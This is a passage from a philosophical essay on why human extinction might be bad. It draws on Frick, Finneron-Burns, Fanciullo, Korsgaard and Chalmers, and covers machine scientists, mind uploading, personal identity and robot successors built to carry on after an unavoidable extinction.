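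This answers the complaint about where to draw the line, but it also limits what the argument can prove. If the seeds had fed people for ten thousand years, the botanists would have little reason to complain about a generation that peacefully decided to be the last. The argument is therefore stronger against extinction now, when many sacrifices have only begun to bring benefits, than against extinction in the distant future.

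On the second criticism, Kaczmarek and Beard admit that they assume a good life is good for the person who is created, but they deny that this alone gives anyone a duty to create her. The duty is to the people who made the sacrifice, and the good lives only affect how much the sacrifice achieves. They point out that we are grateful to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who helped to avert nuclear war during a false alarm, even though many of us would not have been born if the war had happened and so would not have been worse off. This gratitude is a good reason to think that existence can benefit people. But the argument also requires that the dead have complaints, which critics can still deny.

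Even if this argument succeeds, it does not explain why leaving physics unfinished would be bad. Newton seems to have enjoyed his work, and nobody wrongs him by failing to continue it. Knutzen is sceptical of backward-looking reasons and does not rely on them. A successor would also have to do different things to satisfy such reasons. The botanists wanted their seeds to grow into food, so successors that did not eat, however good at physics, could do little for them.

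### Three ways to finish physics

Knutzen describes the processes he values as "multiply realizable by distinct human beings", meaning that it doesn't matter which people carry physics forward. We can test whether it matters that they are people by supposing that somebody will complete the final theory, and that it will be the same whoever completes it.

Even if human physicists complete the theory, which is the best outcome Knutzen could ask for, most people will not understand it, just as most people today don't understand general relativity. Humanity will comprehend nature only in the sense that some people do and can teach others.

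Machines may complete science's unfinished work alongside people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) predicts that artificial intelligence will become "a new participant in the scientific enterprise", while people continue to set social objectives and help interpret results. If a machine found a new theory and physicists learned it from the machine, most of us would be happy to call it at least partly a human achievement. But physicists might be unable to learn it. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) compares this possibility to chess, where the best programs play at a level no human can match and their reasoning does not correspond to human concepts. People could likewise end up with theories that predict experiments extremely accurately but that no human can understand.

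*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) explains why discovery without understanding is a new possibility. Philosophers of science could once treat the two as a single practice, because people had to understand something to discover it. If discovery no longer requires understanding, humanity could survive and possess the correct equations but still fail to reach the goal Knutzen sets for science.

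*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers the objection that machines able to propose, explain and criticise theories could count as members of the scientific community. It replies that science serves human ends and aims at lasting human understanding. On this account, a machine's understanding would not contribute to that aim even if the machine were a member of the community, so only human beings can finish science.

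Knutzen could adopt this account, but he would need a further argument for it. He says that it would be wonderful to possess a systematic comprehension of nature, but he doesn't explain why the possessor must be human. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* gives reasons for people to understand their science, including the danger of control without understanding and the need to check machines whose reliability and aims people can't otherwise confirm. These are good reasons for living people, but like the reasons of justice that Knutzen sets aside, they no longer apply when there are no people.

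Suppose that people die out in 2500 and the machines that worked beside them complete the final theory in 2600, so no human ever learns it. Knutzen can't treat this as a decisive objection, because the early runners in his relay race share in the victory without living to hear about it. Newton, likewise, will never learn the final theory, whether people or machines find it.

The machines would, however, have to be continuing our physics. Knutzen's view does not imply that more achievements would be good wherever in the universe they occurred, so Handfield's unrelated aliens would not have finished what Newton worked on, even if they reached the same theory. The machines could continue our physics without human ancestry, by using human results and pursuing human questions.

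They would also have to be taking part. A relay team hasn't finished the race if its last runner collapses and one of her shoes slides over the line. While people are alive, it may not matter much whether a machine is a colleague or a piece of equipment, because a physicist can try to understand what it produces. After people are gone, a machine that was only equipment would leave behind a correct theory that nobody had understood. The example of the lamps suggests that somebody must also care about the theory. Knutzen tentatively says that enough of the participants might have to find a collective process meaningful, and millions of dead scientists may have done so already. But it's doubtful that their interest could give a point to a discovery made when nobody was left to care. What a machine would need in order to understand and care is a further question, but being human is not itself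 one of the two requirements.

Knutzen emphasises that his view appeals to ordinary human concerns, unlike theories on which history has a cosmic purpose independent of them. It can do so only if people can identify with the project now. Some could happily leave physics to machines they had taught, but not everyone could. Finneron-Burns speaks for those who could not. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she suggests that it may matter to us that human beings do these things, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe. She concludes that humanity would have ended even if machines did everything we can do. She may be right, but physics could still be finished. Someone could accept both points and still want the last physicist to be human. That wish is intelligible, but it looks much like the personal preference that Bennett started with.

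## Humans who survive without reason, culture or a shared history

*Homo sapiens* could last another million years without producing another physicist, because the species continues as long as people keep having children, whatever those children can do. Philosophers have imagined several futures like this, which suggest that people who fear extinction want more than the survival of the species.

### Four futures with people in them

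Near the end of *On the survival of humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick imagines successive human generations that each start from scratch because they don't know that earlier ones existed. The species survives, Frick writes, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost".

If automated nurseries raised the children and told them nothing about the past, these people could still reason, fall in love and be as happy as we are. They could probably talk, too, since deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language among themselves after schools brought them together in the late 1970s. But people who have to invent counting are unlikely to reach calculus within a lifetime. Kant thought human reason could develop fully only if each generation passed on what it had learned, and here no generation would do so.

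On the welfare explanation, nothing has to have gone wrong, because there could be just as many happy lives. But a researcher in one of these generations who found out what was going to happen would have as little reason to begin a two-hundred-year study as Scheffler's last generation, even though billions of people would live after her. Many of the losses Scheffler describes therefore depend on whether later people can inherit anything from us, not only on whether they exist.

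Finneron-Burns describes three more futures. In the one she calls Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. They keep their reason and whatever they remember of medicine and poetry, and their lives may be worth living, but they have lost almost everyone else and every institution that needs more than a handful of people. A total utilitarian would still think this better than extinction, since a few good lives are better than none, but Finneron-Burns suspects most of us would ask what the point was.

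Her example also helps to explain Parfit's second gap. His 80 million survivors matter so much because they could start again. If they couldn't, he would have much less reason to think their deaths made such an enormous difference.

In the Stupid Virus, an infection takes away everyone's ability to reason. There are as many people as before, and they may be healthy and content, but they have no complex language, art, music or science. Finneron-Burns notes that the same could happen without a virus if people came to depend so heavily on technology that they lost their intelligence. She argues that anyone who objects to extinction because it would end the arts, the sciences and moral progress should think this future no better. That is nearly right, but humans who had lost their reason might evolve it again.

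On Korsgaard's account, the infected would be in much the same position as Lonesome George. They would not judge themselves, so they would not need a practical identity or miss having one. If they later died out, they would not lose what we would lose. The virus would be a disaster mainly for the people who saw it coming, and perhaps for everyone who had worked for later generations.

Finneron-Burns's last case is Hell on Earth, where every human life is too wretched to be worth living, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a repressive world government. People still have their reason, their history and possibly their science. They might even belong to a collective agent, since a totalitarian world government could make decisions for everybody and have officials carry them out. Humanity could therefore become an agent without becoming worth preserving, although this government would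 not be the world federation Kant wanted, which was meant to secure everyone's rights.

It is unclear whether humanity in Hell on Earth has ended or has continued but lost its value. Finneron-Burns points out that the answer makes little practical difference. Either way, someone who values humanity only when it flourishes has no reason to regret these people's extinction.

### The Sphinx and the forest

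Frick argues that we have moral reasons to sustain humanity because it has final value. He compares it with natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, which people value for their own sake. He thinks humanity is special because of its capacities for complex language and rational thought, its responsiveness to moral reasons, its art, music and science, and its sense of history. His view explains what is disappointing about the amnesiac generations and the victims of the virus, since they have lost much of what he values in humanity. He leaves open how strong our reasons to preserve humanity are and exactly what they require of us.

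Frick's view is attractive partly because it distinguishes a long history from a large population. Suppose a civilisation needs 100 million people at a time and everyone lives for 80 years. About 1.25 billion people, living in succession, could keep it going for a thousand years. If all 1.25 billion lived at once and had no children, humanity would be gone in 80 years. If everyone is equally happy, the welfare explanation gives no reason to prefer the longer history. Frick says we can respond to a thing's final value by cherishing and protecting it, without wanting more of the same kind. For example, a person who treasures the Great Sphinx of Giza wants it to last but needn't want a second one.

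Finneron-Burns agrees about the Sphinx, but objects that humans die. She compares humanity to a forest. Someone who wants to keep a forest has to plant new trees to replace the old ones, though they don't have to plant another forest.

She thinks this leaves Frick with a difficulty about what has final value. If individual humans have it, we can respect their value without creating more of them, so humanity could die out without anyone failing to respect that value. Frick has told her that he does not intend this conclusion. If humanity has final value and is something greater than individual people, she thinks he needs to explain how we could prolong it without creating more people.

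Frick has a good answer to the second part of this objection. Humanity can be more than its members and still need them, as a forest needs trees. A forester plants saplings for the sake of the forest and stops when there are enough. The comparison supports Frick's claim that we have reason to replace people who die but not to crowd the planet.

The forest analogy also raises two problems. Finneron-Burns asks how many people it takes to make up humanity, and this has no exact answer, just as no exact number of trees makes a forest. This need not trouble Frick much, because we can tell that two trees are not a forest without knowing the minimum number. The second problem is more troubling. The forester plants each tree for the sake of the forest, but unlike a tree, a child whose parents had her only to keep humanity going might reasonably wish that they had wanted her for herself.

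Frick does not think that everything with final value ought to last. He credits Korsgaard with pointing out in conversation that we can respond properly to the value of a concert without being concerned for its survival. His argument covers things that can last a long time if people look after them, such as languages and species. Humanity is one of these, but people also think of it as a story. A story that never ended would not obviously be better. Even if humanity is like a concert in this respect, we can regret its ending early, just as a concertgoer who is happy for the music to finish would mind if somebody cut the power halfway through.

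### Is it reason that matters?

The most obvious loss after the Stupid Virus is reason. Perhaps extinction is bad because it would end rational activity. If so, we should postpone it so that reasoning creatures continue to exist. Clifton concludes that this proposal faces objections similar to those against the welfare explanation, but harder to answer.

The virus example helps explain his slogan that we have reason to make people rational, not to make rational people. Suppose doctors could either cure an infected man or leave him infected and create a new, uninfected person. Both choices might lead to the same amount of rational activity, but only the cure would help someone who needed it. If we value reason for what it does for the people who have it, we have no reason to create people just to have more of it.

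Clifton's other objection to the welfare explanation is that a vast dystopia could contain more happiness than a small utopia. A similar objection also applies here, because the victims of Hell on Earth can still reason, and the officials who oppress them may reason a great deal. This problem seems worse than the original, since someone who adds up happiness can at least condemn a dystopia in which everybody is miserable, but someone who cares only about rational activity cannot.

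A defender might answer that reason has value only when people use it well, and that tyrants don't. This is more plausible, but the defender is now valuing more than rational activity alone.

Clifton goes further in that direction in his dissertation, *On Why Future Generations Matter*. He suggests that postponing extinction matters to the extent that humanity, meaning the human way of life, would flourish as a result. In his view, the welfare of future people matters for the same reason, and not necessarily because we ought to be beneficent towards them. He calls these people our successors, meaning later humans who have a special relation to the living, rather than beings that replace the species.

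His proposal fits the four futures well. The amnesiac generations inherit no way of life, and the infected can no longer follow ours. Two survivors might keep part of our way of life going for a while, but it would hardly flourish, and in Hell on Earth it would not flourish at all.

It is hard to say what the human way of life is. A description of it would have to cover both a medieval peasant and an office worker in modern Tokyo, who live very differently, and one that broad might also cover the amnesiacs. It also seems strange to care about future people's welfare for the sake of a way of life. A child's toothache matters because it hurts, even if humanity would flourish regardless.

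### A thousand lives

Fanciullo argues against all views on which humanity's survival has value beyond the welfare of future people. He has in mind Frick's view, Kaczmarek and Beard's claim about making past sacrifices worthwhile, and the part of Scheffler's work that appeals to the value of humanity itself.

He compares extinction with three futures that go on indefinitely. In future A, every life is miserable. In C, every life falls just short of being worth living, and in D every life is just barely worth living. The extinction he has in mind is peaceful. The last generation lives out its natural span and humanity ends in about 2200, so premature deaths do not affect the comparison.

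Fanciullo thinks extinction is clearly better than A. Anyone who disagreed would have to think humanity so valuable that endless generations should suffer to keep it going. He expects defenders of humanity's value to say that extinction is also better than C, but worse than D.

Fanciullo then imagines turning D into C by changing one life at a time from slightly good to slightly bad. At some point, the future stops being better than extinction. On the welfare explanation, that point comes when the good and bad lives balance. If humanity has value of its own, it should come later, and he asks when.

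His populations are indefinitely large, but 1,000 lives are enough to show the problem. Suppose each good life counts as plus 1, each bad life as minus 1, and extinction as 0. The table shows how good each future is if humanity adds 0, 1 or 100, and if it adds 100 only when total welfare is not negative.

| Good lives | Bad lives | Adds nothing | Adds 1 | Adds 100 | Adds 100 on condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
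| 1,000 (D) | 0 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | −1 | 98 | −2 |
| 450 | 550 | −100 | −99 | 0 | −100 |
| 449 | 551 | −102 | −101 | −2 | −102 |
| 0 | 1,000 (C) | −1,000 | −999 | −900 | −1,000 |

Suppose a defender of humanity's value says that the future with 499 good lives is not better than extinction. If humanity adds the same amount to every future, it can add at most 2, the difference between one slightly bad life and one slightly good one. Fanciullo thinks this is far too little for what philosophers call humanity's final value. If the defender set the amount at 100 instead, the future would stop being better than extinction at 450 good lives. But Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose 100 rather than 90 or 200.

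Perhaps the two kinds of value are too different to weigh exactly. Fanciullo borrows an example from Parfit, who asked whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Neither seems to have been greater, but they don't seem exactly equal either, because one more good paper wouldn't have put Einstein ahead. Parfit called such things imprecisely equal. The future with 499 good lives could be imprecisely equal to extinction.

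Fanciullo replies that C is still supposed to be worse than extinction, so there must be a first future on the way to C that is worse than extinction. Picking which one seems just as arbitrary. The only principled choice he can find is C itself, because it is the first without a single life worth living. But then a future with 999 slightly bad lives and one slightly good one would be no worse than extinction, which he finds hard to believe.

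He concludes that we should be suspicious of the idea that humanity has value of its own, especially as the welfare explanation gives a straightforward answer in every case. He doesn't claim to have disproved the idea, since there might be a fact about how much humanity is worth that we can't discover.

### What a defender of humanity's value can say

It is fair to be suspicious of a value that nobody can measure, but most values are like that. Nobody knows exactly how much privacy a city should give up to prevent one more burglary, but few people conclude that privacy is worth nothing. The welfare explanation has the same problem. An old man may be lonely and in pain but love his garden and his grandchildren. Somebody has to weigh these things before his life can count as plus 1 or minus 1, and any exact answer would be as arbitrary as the value of 100 for humanity.

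A defender who accepts the principle of neutrality has another reply. Fanciullo says that a very small value for humanity would hardly ever determine whether a future was better than extinction, because the welfare of future people would almost always settle that. But this assumes that happy lives count in a future's favour. Frick argues that adding people whose lives are worth living is neutral over a wide range of cases. If he is right about D, its thousand good lives give us no reason to prefer it to extinction, and any such reason must come from humanity's own value.

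The problem with this reply is that Frick accepts that neutrality may be greedy, so the new people humanity needs in order to survive might cancel its value too. He says that a full theory of when a larger population is better or worse is beyond the scope of his paper, but he would need at least part of one to rule this out.

Fanciullo later offered many of his opponents a way to answer his objections. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), he distinguishes outright value views from conditional ones, on which humanity's survival adds value only if some condition holds, for example that future people's lives are worth living on the whole. Fanciullo now thinks that the earlier objections are problems for outright views and that many conditional views avoid them entirely. He adds that conditional views vary greatly, each with its own drawbacks, and still face a challenge.

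In the last column of the table, for example, humanity's value disappears when total welfare falls below zero. The defender can justify this threshold on the grounds that humanity is worth preserving only if its members' lives are good overall. In his first paper, Fanciullo objected that, under this condition, humanity's value would decide whether extinction was worse only when good and bad lives were exactly equal. That is true if the question is whether a future is better than extinction, but how much better it is may also matter. Suppose that preventing extinction would reduce the welfare of people now alive by 50 units, and that the future would contain a total of only 10. If only welfare counts, the loss is greater than the gain, but preventing extinction is worthwhile if humanity's value adds another 100.

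If the condition is abrupt, however, the value of the future drops by 102 when the number of good lives falls from 500 to 499. It is hard to believe that making one person's life slightly worse could eliminate all of humanity's value.

The defender could let humanity's value fade gradually, for example by making it 100 multiplied by the share of lives that are good. The future would then be slightly better than extinction with 477 good lives and slightly worse with 476. The threshold falls there only because we chose 100, so the original objection about arbitrariness applies again. But an arbitrary threshold seems easier to accept than the sudden drop, for the same reason that we can accept not knowing how many trees make a forest.

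The condition could cover more than welfare. The infected and the amnesiac generations might be perfectly content, yet they would lack things that Frick mentions when he explains why humanity is special. A defender could say that humanity has its full value only when there are enough people, they can reason and pass on what they learn, and their lives go well. Finneron-Burns includes similar requirements in her definition of humanity and adds that humans must have human bodies. Each added requirement makes the view fit our reactions better, but also makes it look more like a list of them. Frick can answer that we value a great painting for many reasons at once, and nobody expects a formula for that.

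### Losses in people's lives

Fanciullo's argument has less force against Korsgaard. He sets aside reasons that come from people's attachments, but Korsgaard thinks extinction is bad because it would remove a source of meaning from human lives. In selections from her unfinished book, *The Natural History of the Good*, she argues that anything good is good because it is good for someone. If value always depends on being good for someone, humanity can't have a separate value of its own. People may still value humanity for its own sake, as they value their friends, but its survival can be good only if it is good for someone.

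A critic might reply that meaning is part of welfare. Then the losses Korsgaard describes would be added up with all other gains and losses in welfare, and the future lives in a long history could greatly outnumber the people who lose meaning at the end. But Korsgaard denies that we can add up what is good for different creatures. So she can't say that a future with 499 good lives and 501 bad ones is worse than extinction because it comes to minus 2, and she doesn't need to say how much humanity must be worth to make up the difference.

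The conflict Fanciullo describes remains, but it is now between people. Suppose the living know that all their descendants would have lives like those in C. Having children would keep humanity's projects going, but the children's lives would not be worth living. Handfield expects our descendants to face a choice like this eventually, and thinks the choice may be tragic.

Korsgaard can answer this more clearly than Frick, because she requires that everyone could endorse a good end. A woman whose life was not worth living could hardly endorse her parents' decision to have her so that their work would have a point. The parents might not get what they wanted anyway, since few people could value themselves for having contributed to Hell on Earth.

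Futures in which only some people's lives go very badly are harder to judge, and every generation so far has been like this. If one such person's objection were enough to make having children wrong, it would always have been wrong. Otherwise, Korsgaard has to say how great a risk of a bad life parents may impose on a child, which is no easier to quantify exactly than the value of humanity.

Korsgaard's account also explains why the survival of the species would be so little comfort. The author who runs into the fire to save his novel does it for the sake of readers. If everyone then caught the Stupid Virus, plenty of human beings would be left, but none could read it. The amnesiac generations could learn to read, but they would never know that the book existed. In either case, the author's death would have achieved no more than if humanity had become extinct.

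## Descendants of another species and uploaded minds

The novel that its author saved from the fire might still have readers in a world without *Homo sapiens*. Our descendants could slowly evolve into another species, replace their bodies with machinery, or copy their minds into computers, and still know English and care about literature. Extinction would then be terminal but not final, because we would have successors. They would have closer ties to us than the species that suddenly appears in Scheffler's footnote, because they would be our distant descendants or would remember being us.

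### Who counts as humanity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. He argues that we have no grounds for supposing that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value", as quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis in *Are existential risks just about humanity*. A common test of whether two populations are the same species is whether they can interbreed. If a harmless rearrangement of chromosomes spread until nobody could have fertile children with a person from our time, our descendants would be a new species by that test. But they might live exactly as we do, and it is hard to see what the world would have lost.

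The example works because nothing else changes, though much else might change over half a million years. Bostrom claims only that becoming a different species need not be a catastrophe. Finneron-Burns goes less far, and thinks humanity would have ended if uploaded minds replaced human beings.

Toby Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we gave rise to new kinds of moral agents, he would count them as humanity too. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, instead thinks humans are special because of their intelligence and high degree of sentience. She objects to defining an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, because humanity must die out eventually and evolving into another species would not in itself be a cause for concern. She proposes defining it as the premature extinction of intelligent,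 sentient life that originated on Earth, and later broadens this to cover disasters that leave survivors.

Clever, happy descendants who had lost all concern for right and wrong would satisfy Greaves's definition, but Ord's reason for including successors would not apply to them.

If raccoons evolved high intelligence long after humans went extinct, they would be intelligent life from Earth, but Bostrom says elsewhere that such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Convergence Analysis therefore prefers to speak of "humanity or its descendants". Greaves is less concerned about ancestry, and allows that even a competitor species could take our place without catastrophe. She explains in a footnote that she fundamentally wants large numbers of beings with high well-being. That makes sense on the welfare explanation, but someone who hopes that *we* will survive may not be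 satisfied with a species that isn't descended from us.

### Organisms and minds

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli assumes that we care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is our own. He argues that people who worry about artificial intelligence therefore need a definition of "us" that includes some of our descendants but excludes dangerous machines. He imagines that environmental damage leaves all our descendants with inherited traits that make them a new species, though they still speak some of our languages, appreciate most of our culture and improve on our technology. He suspects that at least some people in the debate would deny that we had gone extinct.

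Sauchelli thinks the answer depends on what each of us is. According to animalism, a person is an organism of the species *Homo sapiens*, while the psychological approach holds that a person is a mind or self. If machines keep a patient's body alive after she has permanently lost her memory and consciousness, an animalist can say she is still there, but a defender of the psychological approach would say she has gone and only her organism remains. Imagined brain transplants seem to favour the psychological approach. If a surgeon moved your brain into another body, and your memories and character went with it, many people would say that you had a new body.

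Ordinary animalism excludes every later species. Sauchelli therefore defines a property, H, had by any individual that is *Homo sapiens* or another kind of biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*. The relation includes ancestry and may also include culture, such as being able to appreciate and develop what we have made. An animalist could then say that each of us is a living organism with H. The psychological approach also has more than one version, because its defenders disagree about whether minds like ours need a biological nervous system. The table shows which successors would be some of us on each view.

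| Successors | We are *Homo sapiens* organisms | We are organisms with H | We are minds that need a biological nervous system | We are minds that could run on a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new species descended from us, with minds like ours | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human brains in artificial bodies | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minds copied into computers | No | No | No | Yes, if they have the right mental life |

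Brains in artificial bodies are an awkward case for animalists. Sauchelli supposes that the environment deteriorates so suddenly that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except their upper brains or nervous systems. They might later return to biological bodies. An animalist has to call this extinction, even if the procedure succeeds and everybody remembers the day before it began. Sauchelli expects many people who worry about extinction to disagree, and thinks they should prefer some version of the psychological approach.

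He also doubts that a property as open-ended as H could determine our nature, because an account of what we are should not need an extra clause whenever evolution produces a suitable new species.

The psychological approach also has surprising consequences. If our existence depends on continuous memory, an infection that erased everyone's memories overnight would destroy us all, even though eight billion healthy people would wake up the next morning. And if minds can run on computers, some machines that were never human might count as part of "us". They could still be dangerous, just as a tyrant who killed everyone else would still be one of us, so no definition of "us" can be relied on to exclude everything dangerous. Sauchelli doubts that present AI systems count as part of "us", because he isn't convinced that anything digital can have the kind of phenomenal consciousness, or subjective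 experience, that we have.

### Slow replacement and sudden copying

Nobody can yet copy a human mind. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the company Eon Systems has simulated the 139,255 neurons of a fruit fly's brain and connected them to a simulated body. The simulated fly walks and grooms its antennae, but it cannot form memories. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many. Scientists at Stanford plan to spend five years collecting data for a digital twin of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful.

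Philosophers can still ask what would happen if the technology worked. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines that every month somebody replaces 1 per cent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old parts did. After one month he is surely still Dave. Each later step is just as small, so it seems he must still be Dave after a hundred months, when his brain is entirely silicon.

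As Dave's neurons were replaced one by one, his consciousness would have to disappear suddenly, fade, or remain throughout. It is hard to believe that replacing a single neuron could end it. If it faded, Dave might at some point see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that his vision was as good as ever. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Dave's consciousness would remain.

The argument about Dave's identity is weaker than the one about his consciousness. Removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but eventually no heap is left. Chalmers admits that survival might likewise come in degrees, so that the procedure slowly kills Dave. He replies that our brains already replace their matter over the years, and nobody thinks this slowly kills us. But living tissue that renews itself is still living tissue, and an animalist will think this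 is what matters.

In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, Olson argues that a material thing can change all its parts over time, but not all at once. Copying a mind by scanning the brain moves no matter, so he thinks it cannot move a person, just as you cannot send a shoe by telegraph. The organism stays behind, whether or not the scan destroys it. Gradual replacement avoids this objection, but Olson also thinks that we appear to be organisms, and that no computer could once have been an embryo.

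Olson illustrates the problem with two societies that own the same scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants a replica to answer questions about his work, because interrogating the man himself would be cruel. The Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself to attract visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing. If copying the scan revives Wittgenstein, the British cannot get a mere replica, and Olson considers it indisputable that a person differs from a replica of him.

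Chalmers raises a similar difficulty by supposing the scan leaves Dave unharmed. There are then two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave, and most of us would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends. But if DigiDave is only a copy while the original lives, it is strange that destroying the original should make him Dave. One reply comes from Parfit, who thought a person could survive in the sense that matters without being identical to whoever came afterwards. Dave might survive in this sense as both BioDave and DigiDave. Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive copying but says he would hesitate to undergo it.

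Other philosophers are divided too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey in which 931 professional philosophers were asked whether a person would survive if a machine destroyed her and rebuilt her elsewhere from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that she would survive, and 31 per cent the view that she would die. Among those who favoured a psychological view of identity, 67 per cent chose survival, as did 12 per cent of those who favoured a biological view.

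### A person, a species and a nation

"Would we survive?" can be a question about the individuals now alive, about *Homo sapiens*, or about some collective to which we belong. Chalmers and Olson disagree about the survival of individuals. Slow evolution raises no special problem there, because nobody changes species during their lifetime. People would be born and die as they do now, and after enough generations their descendants would no longer be *Homo sapiens*.

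A collective can persist when none of its original members do. In 1835 the British government borrowed money to compensate slave owners after abolishing slavery in most of its empire, and it finished repaying the debt in 2015. By then everyone alive in 1835 had died, most of them over a century earlier. Women had gained the vote, and most of Ireland had left the country. Yet it was still the same state that had taken on the debt, which is why it owed the money. The nation had persisted even though, on both animalism and the psychological approach, none of its people from 1835 had.

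It was the same nation because Parliament, the Treasury and the courts had continued to operate, and each new generation had accepted the obligations it inherited. Its citizens' species does not explain this, since France's citizens were also *Homo sapiens* and did not owe the money.

An individual can also persist without the collective. Suppose a woman copies her mind into a computer just before a disaster kills everyone else. If copying preserves a person, she may live for thousands of years, but she would have no fellow citizens. She could make ten billion copies of herself and hold elections, but the copies would all start with the same memories. They might eventually become a people, once their separate lives had made them different enough to disagree.

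Sauchelli sets this kind of question aside in a footnote, where he treats "us" as the sum of me and each of you rather than as a structured social object. He says that other approaches would not substantially change his main points. They make a large difference to Korsgaard's account, because a theory of what I am does not settle who can join me. A company's shareholders may include people, pension funds and other companies, so a shareholder who learns that she is an organism has not learned whether the company may sell shares to a pension fund. Similarly, human beings might be organisms and still have uploaded minds as fellow citizens.

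### What the collective would have to pass on

Successors could continue Korsgaard's collective agent only if they took over earlier members' roles in its institutions and treated those members' decisions as binding until properly changed. They need not be the same individuals. If copying preserves people, an uploaded judge could go on hearing cases in her court. If Olson is right, the original judge has died and the upload is a new judge who remembers her cases, but the court could appoint the new judge and continue.

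Slow evolution would make the succession even easier. Every child would belong to the same species as her parents, so there would be no first generation of the new species that a world federation could deny citizenship.

Kant assumed that the parties to his worldwide contract would be human, but his reasons for including them apply more widely. Uploaded minds would need electricity, computers and land to put them on. If they claimed a right to the meadow where Ana's animals graze, they and Ana would need a court independent of both. The successors would have to be able to make claims and respect those of others, so the Kantian argument, like Ord's definition, favours moral agents of any species.

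Copying people would, however, disrupt the federation's rules on voting and property. If every citizen has one vote, a citizen who makes a million copies of himself could win an election without persuading anybody. The federation would need to decide whether DigiDave gets his own vote and who owns the house. People might reasonably want to agree on those rules before allowing copies.

Even with good rules, institutions may survive without preserving what people valued in them. The Nazis never formally repealed Germany's democratic constitution of 1919, but a liberal who had helped to write it would have taken little comfort in the German state's survival. Korsgaard thinks that people find value in contributing to humanity's continuing life, so successors who kept the federation but abandoned everything earlier generations had worked for would not give her what she wants. Successors would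 need to understand what they had inherited and find some of it worth continuing, but they would not have to preserve every value, since the British state changed a great deal between 1835 and 2015.

Someone also has to benefit. Uploaded minds without phenomenal consciousness might still pass laws and repay debts, and List and Pettit's conditions for group agency would not rule them out. But if value is tethered, a just law has to be good for somebody, and nothing would be good for these minds. The reformer who worked for justice would have no more beneficiaries than if everyone had died. This risk is serious with copying but much smaller with slow evolution, because successors would inherit living brains from their parents.

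Although Korsgaard's species-being is a person's identification with her own species, the "we" it involves may not have to be limited to humans. People already say that we learned to control fire, even though the first to do so were probably earlier members of the genus *Homo*, who lived before *Homo sapiens* existed. If we can include those ancestors in our history, a later species could include us in theirs, and say "we invented writing".

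## Machines built to carry on after an unavoidable extinction

Machine successors could be built without copying anyone's brain. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) imagine that climate change or an incurable virus is making the earth uninhabitable, and that people can neither stop it nor move to another planet. Humanity uses its remaining time to build humanoid robots with human-like dispositions and as much human knowledge as possible. The extinction is terminal because every human dies, but not final because the robots carry on.

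The plan suits slow disasters, because a sudden nuclear war would leave no time to carry it out unless robots were already in storage. Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. In the novel, a mother fears that her sick daughter Josie will die, and wants Josie's robot companion, Klara, to take the girl's place. Klara has to watch Josie until she can reproduce Josie's behaviour. The successors would learn about people in much the same way, without brain scans. A robot modelled on a particular woman would receive her memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, and its makers would derive her character from her life history. Other robots would not be modelled on any one person, and would start with typical human psychology and general knowledge.

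Lavazza and Vilaça think these robots would probably lack phenomenal consciousness. Because they also consider sentient beings the main source of value in the universe, they accept that the robots would preserve only part of what extinction destroys. But the robots might behave morally, for example by accepting damage to help another, even if their motives were not moral in the usual sense. They could also try to recreate something like human beings by restarting life from chemicals or speeding up the evolution of simple organisms. For these reasons, Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots would have a new kind of value, more than a tool's but less than a sentient being's.

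Restarting life is the better reason, but most of the value would belong to the creatures that came later. A seed bank is valuable for a similar reason, and nobody thinks this gives the building moral status. The robots would also have to repair the planet or wait for it to recover, since whatever killed us could kill our replacements. Unlike a seed bank, they could teach the new people to read our books. Without teachers, those people would resemble Frick's generations who don't know that anyone lived before them.

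### Choosing whom to copy

There would probably be too few robots to copy everyone. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to give young people priority and whether to exclude criminals. If experience matters most, there is a case for copying people with rich inner lives, perhaps artists, or old people who have been through a great deal. That seems a poor reason if the robots are unconscious, because they would inherit only the behaviour those inner lives produced. Copying the kindest people might not work either. A society of gentle, submissive Klaras could cope badly with an energy shortage, and toughness sometimes helps people live together.

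The designers would also have to decide how long the robots should last. A fixed lifespan would give them a reason to build replacements. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest it might even help consciousness develop, since only humans seem to know that they will die.

They doubt that people could settle all this by voting, because cultures disagree deeply, time would be short, and nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. They would instead give the choice to a machine-learning system. Experts would train it, with the whole world supervising, to work out which traits would best express the value of life on earth and still let the robots survive. The system might avoid some of the biases of human experts, and people could vote on whether to use it.

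But training a system to recognise good character requires examples of good character, and a Buddhist monk and a Prussian general would supply different ones. Lavazza and Vilaça acknowledge that data and designers can be biased, and that the choice is partly moral. They also want a system that works well on new cases, but no society of robots has ever existed, so nobody could check its predictions about one. The vote on whether to use the system may therefore matter more than they suggest, because if everyone had accepted the procedure, the successors would be humanity's choice and not just their manufacturer's.

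### Insurance without a beneficiary

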